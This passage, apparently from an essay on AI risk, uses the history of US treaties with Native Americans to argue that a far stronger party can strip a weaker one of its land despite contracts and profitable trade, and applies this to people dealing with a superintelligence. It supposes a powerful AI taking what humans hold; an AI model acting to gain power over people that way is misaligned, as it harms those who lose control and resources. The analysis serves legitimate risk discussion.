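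The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney compared the number of treaties with Native Americans to the number of battles. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of their 1994 article, says that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, and that war later became the main way to settle disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change in the 1840s and links it to the standing army the United States set up during the Mexican War. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, which gave them a reason to negotiate. In terms of the table above, a standing army made taking easier.

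Counting treaties as trade makes the record look more peaceful than it was, because a stronger buyer can use the threat of force to get a lower price. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the American government did this. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used software to compare the language of about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and rank them by harshness. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the tribes. A constitutional change in 1871, which took treaty-making away from the president, made little difference. Spirling infers that when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, the details of that side's institutions do little for the weaker side. This suggests that a well-drafted contract with a superintelligence might not protect people by itself.

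The comparison is inexact because people are building the AI and may be able to influence what it wants, while Native Americans had no such influence over the settlers. But the record shows that the weaker side can lose nearly all its land even when trade is long and profitable.

Trade could even speed up that loss. In an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, President Thomas Jefferson wrote that the government would expand its trading houses and be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt. *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison* gives his reason, which was that people who owed more than they could pay became willing to give up land. In Angola, credit had protected villagers because the traders wanted rubber that still had to be gathered from the forest, but the land Jefferson wanted was already there.
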